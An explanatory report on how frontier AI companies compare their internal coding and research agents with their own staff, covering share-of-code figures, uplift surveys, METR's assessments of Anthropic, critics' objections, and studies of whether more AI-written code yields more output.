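# AI companies' reports comparing their internal AI agents with their own research staff

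## What companies compare when they set AI agents beside their research staff

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable AI models and now use them to help make the next ones. Much of this help comes from agents, which are AI models that can run commands, edit files and carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are long accounts of how the agents' work compares with that of the companies' own staff.

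A company that says its agents do the work of its researchers may have counted lines of code, polled its employees, timed a contest, or had one AI model grade the work sessions of another. These methods measure different things, so one can give a large number and another a small number for the same agents.

OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. "AI R&D" has no settled definition either. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University policy center, limits the term to scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The share of R&D that a company reports as done by agents can therefore depend on the definition it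 chooses.

### The work of a research team

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has tried to list everything a researcher at a frontier AI developer does. It modeled its list on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks and that economists use to study automation. O*NET's closest entry to this job is too vague to help much (one task is, roughly, to solve problems involving hardware and software). Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes more than sixty narrower tasks, in six groups that follow the course of a project: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

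For example, a team might want its next model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Somebody first has to decide that this problem deserves people and computing power ahead of others. The team then designs a remedy, such as new practice problems and an experiment to test them, and builds the dataset and the code. It runs the training, watching for crashes and keeping the hardware working. It then analyzes the results to see whether the mistakes became rarer and whether anything else got worse. Finally, it reports the findings to the people who decide whether the change goes into the next large model.

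Building software leaves the clearest records. An engineer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues or automated tools review. Once they accept the changes, these join the shared codebase as merged code. Each pull request and merge has a date, an author and a size, so a computer can count them. Running experiments also leaves logs. OpenAI reports the number of experiments per active experimenter, but warns that its computing power has grown over the same period.

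The rest of the research work is harder to count. Analysis and communication produce documents and messages, but their number is a poor measure of their value. OpenAI did find one useful count, the number of posts to an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Posts have declined, which OpenAI interprets as a sign that agents now solve many of those problems. Deciding and designing leave the fewest records. For example, a researcher may save a month of work by talking a colleague out of a bad idea over lunch, but the conversation won't be logged.

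The countable steps are also the ones that take up the time. In earlier interviews, AI researchers told Epoch AI that forming a hypothesis is quick and implementing it is slow, and that both are crucial. Any figure weighted by hours or volume of output will therefore give little weight to choosing what to do. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six steps and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction. That is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because a plan takes few words whether a person or an agent writes it.

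Epoch AI presents its list as a first attempt and warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research. For instance, an AI that passes its results directly to other AIs may not need a memo summarizing them. Success at separate tasks also does not amount to completing a project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) grant that AI can do much of the software engineering and dataset creation, but see an obvious gap in the evidence on whether it can carry out a research project from beginning to end.

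### Five kinds of published figure

The simplest figure is the share of code that AI wrote, which Anthropic put at more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. The share does not measure how much of that code people would have written without an agent. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude, its family of models, for exploratory tools and long-deferred clean-up that would otherwise not have happened.

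Other tests reuse work that staff have already finished. The developer takes an old pull request by one of its engineers, restores the codebase to its state before the change, and tells an agent what the change should achieve. Automated tests then check the agent's version. OpenAI has reported scores from such tests in its system cards, the documents published with a model that describe its capability and safety testing. A high score means that agents can make the sort of changes that staff make, once someone has worked out what to change. It doesn't show whether an agent would have noticed that the software needed the change, because the instructions already tell the agent what to achieve.

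Companies also ask their staff how much faster they work with AI. They want to estimate uplift, the ratio of what a person produces with AI to what the same person would produce without it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked employees on its research teams to compare their output with its newest model to their likely output with no AI at all, on projects they would have worked on regardless. OpenAI's November 2026 update to *Research acceleration* describes a less direct method, which was to ask researchers how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. Both kinds of answers show how much staff value the tools, but nobody observed what the same people would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

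An experiment can measure both sides of the comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a small pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older model's group had reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the newer model with the older one, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI.

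In a direct contest, the company gives agents and people the same problem and scores them the same way. Anthropic did this with the open AI safety question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on it for about a week, while a group of agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses. Each side was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Such a contest can show who gets further on a problem that someone has already chosen and knows how to score, but not who would have chosen a better problem. Anthropic notes that people chose this one and wrote the scoring rubric.

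The remaining figures are counts and ratings of what agents do in the companies' daily work. OpenAI adds up its agents' running time, converts it into eight-hour days and compares the total with the workdays of its research organization. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an AI model judge how often agents succeed at what staff ask of them. Anthropic has also built an index of its research work from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a piece of work when the model can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

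Figures like these show how much work passes to agents and how closely people oversee it, but not how many researchers the agents could replace. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) makes this point about the count of agent workdays. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing, and there is no fixed rate for converting its hours into a person's. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own far more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

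### Share, speed and pace

Readers can easily draw a conclusion about one quantity from a figure that measures another. They mostly confuse the share of the work that AI does, the speed of the person who uses it, and the pace at which AI models improve.

AI's share of the code can overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and agents take over all of it without taking any of her time. The agents now write 100% of the code, but she still needs 60% of the time to finish a week's work, so she is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. More generally, if a fraction *f* of her time goes to work that AI speeds up by a factor *s*, her overall speed rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the time she spends on other work limits her overall speed. The example is also generous, because somebody has to check the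 agents' code, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. AI's share of the code can also understate the speedup, because an agent that finds a one-line fault that had stalled a team for a week adds almost nothing to that share.

Faster research labor may not speed up research by the same factor, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power for experiments. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an essay written for debates about AI risk, defines a fivefold acceleration of labor as whatever would be as useful to an AI company as having its employees run five times faster. It adds that research into more powerful models would not necessarily go five times faster. OpenAI calls computing power another gating factor, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

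METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown over roughly the past year at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' account of the assessment, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

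Part of that gap may be exaggeration, since the estimate of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews. Part of it comes from the baselines, because the staff compared themselves with a world without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress before October 2025, when the staff already had AI tools. The 1.9 figure also measures the whole change in pace, and METR attributes most, but not all, of that change to AI. Dividing one number by the other therefore doesn't show how much of the staff's speedup turns into faster progress in the models.

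OpenAI's November update distinguishes between the inputs to research (agents, data, human labor and computing power), the process that turns them into model capabilities, and the outputs, which are the improvements in the models. Spending on agents is an input, and the pace of progress is an output. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish the extent of automation from its effect on progress. They recommend reading several measures together because no single one tracks either perfectly.

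### Why companies publish the figures

Companies make these comparisons partly because of their own safety policies. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, and some of these thresholds concern AI research itself. To judge whether a model has reached one of those, a company needs evidence about what its agents do in-house. Anthropic used a staff survey for this purpose in its February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

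The choice of quantity matters because a threshold may concern pace, while the most readily available figures concern share or speed. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed it, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

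Both companies also say they want to inform the public. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to report their progress toward recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors, and it hopes its reports will encourage shared standards of measurement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave as a reason that most of the research happens inside the frontier companies, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how fast it is going. The figures also serve as advertising, since both companies sell coding agents of the kind their reports describe.

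## Three views of what the companies' figures show

Anthropic and OpenAI believe that agents are already speeding up AI research. Several critics think the companies' figures make the speedup look bigger than it is. Others, including METR, say that such figures cannot support important decisions until outsiders can test them.

These views overlap. In May 2026 METR called Anthropic's evidence about automated research inadequate. In November, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Ramez Naam, one of the critics, expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has.

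### Research is already speeding up

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give the fullest version of this argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They compare Claude's progress to an employee's career. A new engineer gets specific instructions, such as to repair a broken export button. An experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next. Favaro and Clark say people can now give Claude a goal without a method, but that it is still much worse than skilled staff at choosing goals.

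Their evidence is that several measures have improved together. Engineers merge more code, staff say they produce more, agents need fewer corrections, and each new model does better at a fixed experiment in speeding up a training script. Favaro and Clark admit that the measures are imperfect, and that the growth in lines of code, for instance, almost certainly exaggerates the growth in productivity. But the measures have different flaws, so a single error is unlikely to explain all the improvements. Enthusiastic employees may exaggerate in a poll, for example, but that doesn't make a script run faster. The measures do share one weakness, which is that they would all improve if agents became much better at well-specified tasks, even if choosing what to do still held back the research as a whole.

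OpenAI describes a similar pattern and concludes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Its researchers contribute code faster, run more experiments and give agents longer tasks. They also ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its office hours for failing experiments. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set the priorities and judge the results, and that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures.

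All this matters more if AI advances mainly through incremental work rather than flashes of insight, as Favaro and Clark argue it does. They say that big ideas such as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are now good at that kind of work. A month earlier, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had made the related point that many of an AI researcher's tasks come down to jobs that would take a person a few hours. Models had already passed that length on METR's measure of time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time.

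The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He argues that in both fields, great persistence can turn up many fairly easy results that people have missed. The comparison may overstate what the agents can do in AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas a change to a model may need a large and expensive training run before anyone knows whether it helped.

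Favaro and Clark draw a cautious conclusion and a bolder one from these premises. The cautious one assumes that Claude never learns to choose good research problems, a task they describe as a single-digit percentage of the work. If agents take over the rest, people can spend most of their time choosing problems, and each person directs far more work than before. A researcher who used to spend most of her week getting one experiment to run could plan and judge several. METR's November assessment gives this view some support, since most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express.

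But people can steer more work only while they can keep up with what the agents produce. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic's staff already have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue. They cite Amdahl's law, the computing principle behind the earlier example of a researcher whose agents write all her code.

The bolder conclusion is that research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models what they would have done next at moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Newer models gave better answers than older ones. At other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about a fifth of the time. The test therefore shows improvement, but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

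The companies don't claim certainty. Favaro and Clark think it unlikely but possible that progress will flatten, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce good judgment. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The companies also don't present the speedup purely as good news. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company published its figures. His call is weak evidence that the figures are not only advertising, although a warning about a powerful product can also advertise it.

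### The figures overstate the change

Ryan Greenblatt, Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus have each argued that people read too much into figures about AI's progress. Greenblatt doubts that the share of code written by AI is a good measure of productivity. Naam doubts that faster research will in turn speed up further research. Marcus criticizes an outside benchmark that Anthropic relies on.

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which published his argument in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* around October 2025. He was responding to a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt thought the claim was true of only a minority of teams.

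Greenblatt also argued that even if AI did write 90% of the code, this would be less impressive than it sounds. AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, so people produce a lot of it. Staff may also use AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it, or to try out their own company's product. Both raise AI's share of the code by much more than they raise the staff's output. He guessed that engineers at such a company would be less than twice as productive as they would be without AI.

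Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code in a day and has an agent write another 900 for a web page that displays her results more neatly. AI wrote 90% of that day's code, but apart from the web page, she got about as much done as she would have without the agent.

One reader objected in the comments that engineers are responsible for the code they merge, so such a small gain would mean that code quality had fallen a long way. That doesn't follow, because well-written code can still do a job that hardly matters. Extra work isn't always low-value, though. Favaro and Clark describe hundreds of fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which they say nobody would otherwise have made and which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

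Greenblatt thought the share of merged lines written by AI had some predictive value, and he asked Anthropic to publish it in an official document with a precise definition. He said he trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards far more than its chief executive's offhand remarks. Favaro and Clark gave a defined figure in June 2026, and it was well above Greenblatt's estimate from the previous autumn. His argument about productivity applies equally to the new figure. But he may have expected too little from 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he predicted a speedup of at most 1.3 times for the year, below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

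Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of improving AI on its own. Many people in the industry expect an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than the last one did. Naam estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

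Suppose researchers make an AI system 10% better. The better system then finds a further improvement of 2%, which leads to another of 0.4%, and so on. The improvements soon die out and total less than 13%. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to lead to another of the same size, so the loop in this example would have to be five times stronger.

Noahpinion summarizes Naam's reasons for thinking the loop is weak. OpenAI's data suggest that agents can automate only short pieces of research. Each increase in AI's ability adds less speed than the last. Faster progress also needs exponentially more computing power and money. If Naam is right, a company can truthfully report enormous growth in its use of agents while gaining less from each increase.

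Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Less than six weeks after he published, METR reported a clear acceleration at Anthropic. METR had data on unreleased models that Naam lacked, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. But AI can speed up research without making it self-sustaining. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step requires more resources. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

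Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticized METR's graph of time horizons in May 2026. He was not writing about the companies' records of their own work, but Favaro and Clark begin their case with that graph. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an AI-written summary, he objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers software tasks, which are weak evidence of broader abilities. He also thinks that some of the improvement comes from symbolic tools added to the models. Another summary, by Clawdbytes (2026), emphasizes that finishing half of a set of software tasks is far from doing most human work reliably.

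Favaro and Clark answer part of this in a footnote, where they say the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate. That supports their claim about how fast models are improving, but the practical problem remains. Someone still has to find out which of an agent's results are wrong, which reduces the time the agent saves.

### Outsiders cannot yet test the figures

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that a sound conclusion can rest on poor evidence. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or in any other field. METR agreed, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Readers couldn't have judged from Anthropic's report alone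 whether its conclusion was right.

Besides finding the staff survey weak, METR noted that Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but not whether AI might speed research up substantially before then, which could also be dangerous. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which allowed for corrections that Anthropic planned to make, dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept the others.

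Anthropic was using that survey to show that a model could not do certain research work. A company has a reason to report low figures when it argues that a model is safe and high figures when it sells coding agents. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by lowering every company figure.

Chan and colleagues give other reasons why the evidence could be wrong in either direction. Test questions may leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Most tests also have agents work alone, which may be a poor guide to what they achieve with people. Companies will probably publish their strong results, which help with marketing and recruiting, and may leave out weak ones. But some strong results, such as agents doing better alone than with people, are awkward for companies because they might make the public worry about unemployment or about losing control of AI.

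Independent researchers also have trouble measuring these effects. METR (2026) said in February that its experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers may well be the ones AI helps most, and METR thinks their absence probably made its estimate of the speedup too low.

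METR's November assessment of Anthropic has similar problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several that METR pointed out. The index of benchmarks covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR also warned that its figure could prove too low if agents later automate more kinds of research. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate varies widely with how METR analyzes the benchmarks and shrinks when it includes models from other companies.

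These uncertainties affect decisions by companies and governments. Chan and colleagues mention that companies need to know whether human reviewers can keep up with agents, and that governments might require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research. They point out that there is very little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, or on how often human reviewers miss AI's errors.

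They recommend reading several measures together, which could reveal such problems. For example, they would be concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. Companies could report the more sensitive figures in confidence to governments, which could combine them into industry-wide totals.

The main difficulty with this view is that if agents really are speeding up AI research, a government that waits for good measurements may act too late. METR itself drew a conclusion from imperfect evidence in both May and November, and each time explained what was wrong with the evidence.

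### The questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to seven questions.

- Does more code mean more output? Favaro and Clark treat the growth in merged code as a rough sign of a real gain. Greenblatt says that nobody knows how to convert AI's share of the code into a speedup.

- Do past tasks stand for present work? OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time, and a set of changes that staff made months ago may contain few of them.

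- Can staff judge their own speed? Anthropic finds its employees' estimates plausible, if somewhat high, while METR considers such estimates weak evidence. The wording of the question matters as well. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they created with AI, not how much time it saved them. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour may have saved days of work that she would never have bothered to do.

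- Do contests carry over to open research? Anthropic's agents did far better than two researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a strong one, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic puts into production.

- Can a model grade its own share of the work? A model judge can read far more work sessions than people have time for. But when Claude grades Claude, Anthropic has to show that the judge isn't biased, and its staff may not agree with one another about what counts as leading a project.

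- Does individual speed become progress? Favaro and Clark expect bottlenecks to hold back some of the gains and still think that Anthropic moves much faster than it used to. Naam expects each further gain to be harder to get, however fast the people and agents work.

- Who can check? Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

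## The share of code written by AI

The share of code that a company reports as written by AI depends on which code it counts and how it identifies AI-written code. Either choice can change the result by tens of percentage points, even if nobody works any differently.

### How companies credit code to AI

Google engineers published an exact definition of AI's share of code in 2024, when AI mostly completed lines that a person had begun. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) divides the number of characters in accepted AI suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters, excluding pasted text. By this measure, AI's share was 50%.

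Leaving out pasted text can change the AI share a lot. If an engineer types 100 characters, accepts 100 from AI and pastes in 200 from an older file, her AI share is 50% without the pasted text and 25% with it.

Companies now tend to measure AI's share of code by looking at the finished change, since counting keystrokes makes less sense once an agent writes whole files. Anthropic counts merged lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that labels whole pull requests as created by AI. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests had the label. A labeled pull request may include lines written by a person, and the researchers couldn't see how the company decided which ones to label.

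Outsiders don't have such records and have to infer AI's share from the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize Python functions written by AI. They ran it on more than 30 million changes that developers had saved to GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The estimate is for the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. This method doesn't rely on companies' own reports, but the classifier can mistake AI-written code for human-written code, or the reverse, especially when a person has edited what the AI wrote.

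### The figures from Anthropic and Google

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only lines merged to production. Researchers write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a script that plots the results of one experiment. The broader count may therefore describe researchers' work better, but it is harder to measure and includes the throwaway code that AI produces most easily.

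The same footnote gives two reasons why 80% may be too low. The system that credits lines to Claude misses some of the lines Claude wrote. The remaining lines also include auto-generated code, which no person wrote by hand. For instance, a conventional program might produce hundreds of lines from a template.

These corrections could close most of the gap between the two figures. Anthropic credits Claude with about 80 of every 100 merged lines. It doesn't give the size of either correction, but if, for illustration, Claude wrote another 5 lines that the system missed and conventional software generated 6, people would have written the remaining 9. Claude would then have written 85 of the 94 lines written by Claude or a person, or about 90%.

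Google's share has also risen quickly. Pichai (2024), Google's chief executive, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of all the company's new code. In *Cloud Next ’26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. Both times, he was describing code that AI generated and engineers then approved. He didn't say whether Google counts lines or characters, what it leaves out, or whether it calculated all three figures the same way.

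The engineers' 50% figure came out four months before Pichai's "more than a quarter", so the two probably measure different things. Pasted text could explain the difference, as in the example above, but Google hasn't said that it does.

Pichai's figures cover all of Google, including staff who work on Maps and YouTube as well as those who train its AI models. Anthropic's figure also covers its whole codebase, though AI is a much larger part of its work. Neither company gives a separate share for its research staff, so the figures can't show whose researchers rely more on AI.

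### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected programmers to still decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure.

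Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code, he was wrong. The six months he gave ended in September 2025, and that fall AI wrote only 50% of the code even at Google, which builds its own AI coding tools.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, read the forecast more generously and asked whether it had come true at Anthropic. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, Amodei had called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said when pressed that he meant many teams but not all. In September he had given a looser figure of "70, 80, 90%".

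Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines of code Anthropic was merging at the time. He excluded code that AI generates as training material for other models, but included code that nobody would otherwise have written, as long as it was the sort of thing staff might do. He thought that counting one-off scripts as well would probably put the share closer to 90% than to 50%. His evidence came partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, which readers can't check.

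Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May 2026, near the end of that period, is "more than 80%". That may still be short of the forecast, or the corrections in the footnote may be enough to bring it to 90%. Either way, if Greenblatt's estimate for fall 2025 was about right, Amodei correctly predicted a rapid rise but expected it several months too soon.

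### An 80% share and eight times the code

When AI writes 80% of an engineer's code, her productivity may be unchanged or five times as high. Suppose she used to merge 100 lines a day. If she still merges 100, with an agent writing 80 of them, and spends the time she saves instructing the agent and checking its work, she is no faster. If she still writes 100 lines herself and agents add another 400 that are just as useful, she is five times as productive.

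More generally, let *s* be AI's share, and let *h* be the number of lines not credited to AI divided by the engineer's old total. Her new total is then *R* = *h* / (1 − *s*) times the old one. In the example, *s* is 0.8 in both cases, but *h* is 0.2 in the first and 1 in the second, so *R* is 1 and 5 respectively. Someone has to count the total number of lines to find out which case applies.

Anthropic reports an eightfold increase in merged code per engineer, but gives two different baselines. In the body of *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the introduction, engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025".

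The introduction's baseline differs from the 2024 baseline if it includes 2025, because Anthropic says that output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. For example, if engineers averaged 100 lines a day in each of the first four years and 200 in the fifth, the five-year average would be 120. Eight times that is 960 lines, compared with 800 if the baseline is 2024. The introduction may mean only the years before 2025, in which case the two claims agree.

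The eightfold increase and the 80% share are also difficult to reconcile. With *R* at 8 and *s* at 0.8, *h* is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. An engineer would therefore be merging, in lines that Anthropic does not credit to Claude, as much as 1.6 times everything she used to merge. If she wrote all of those lines by hand, she would be writing 60% more than before she had any help. That is hard to believe when one employee reports having written no code for about five months.

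The footnote could explain why the lines not credited to Claude outnumber all the lines an engineer used to merge. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, Anthropic credits 640 to Claude and leaves 160 uncredited. If the system misses a tenth of what Claude writes, Claude wrote about 711 lines, leaving 89. If conventional software generated 60 of those, the engineer wrote only 29 by hand, less than a third of what she used to merge.

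Anthropic says the share is "more than" 80%, and at 90% the lines not credited to AI would be only 0.8 times the old total. The share also describes the whole company's code, while the eightfold increase describes a typical engineer, and a few people who run many agents could greatly affect the company's share. The two figures can both be right, but the fifth of the code not credited to AI is a poor guide to how much people still write themselves.

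Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll, its research staff gave a median estimate of about four times the output. The company also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have less reason to pad their code. But an agent can still write more code than a task needs, even if nobody intends it to.

### Whether more code means more output

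AI's share got this high at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

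Other things changed at the company over that period, so He and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI tools with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, measured in pull requests. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then rose further as the developer used it more.

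The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42% under other statistical methods. Even so, a company where AI created about 90% of the pull requests seems to have gained far less than one might expect from that share. Greenblatt's guess that engineers with a 90% AI share would be less than twice as productive as they would be without AI looks reasonable in this case.

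The researchers found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers point out that none of these checks measures what the added code accomplished. They couldn't tell, for example, whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

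The gain was also larger in newer projects. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's codebase dates only from 2021, so its gain may be closer to that of the newer projects. Anthropic can also use its own models before anyone else.

A pull request is still far from a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to the release of new software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. It used earlier developers for comparison because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

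They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The effect shrinks at almost every step toward a release.

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
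| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with more human effort, such as code review. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the two, which means more code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

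A simplified version shows how strong this limit is. Let *X* be the output of the previous stage and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that the next stage produces *Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises *Y* by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of *X* raises *Y* by only about 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but *Y* has a ceiling with any weights unless people put in more effort or AI takes over some of their work.

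Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025 in three of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

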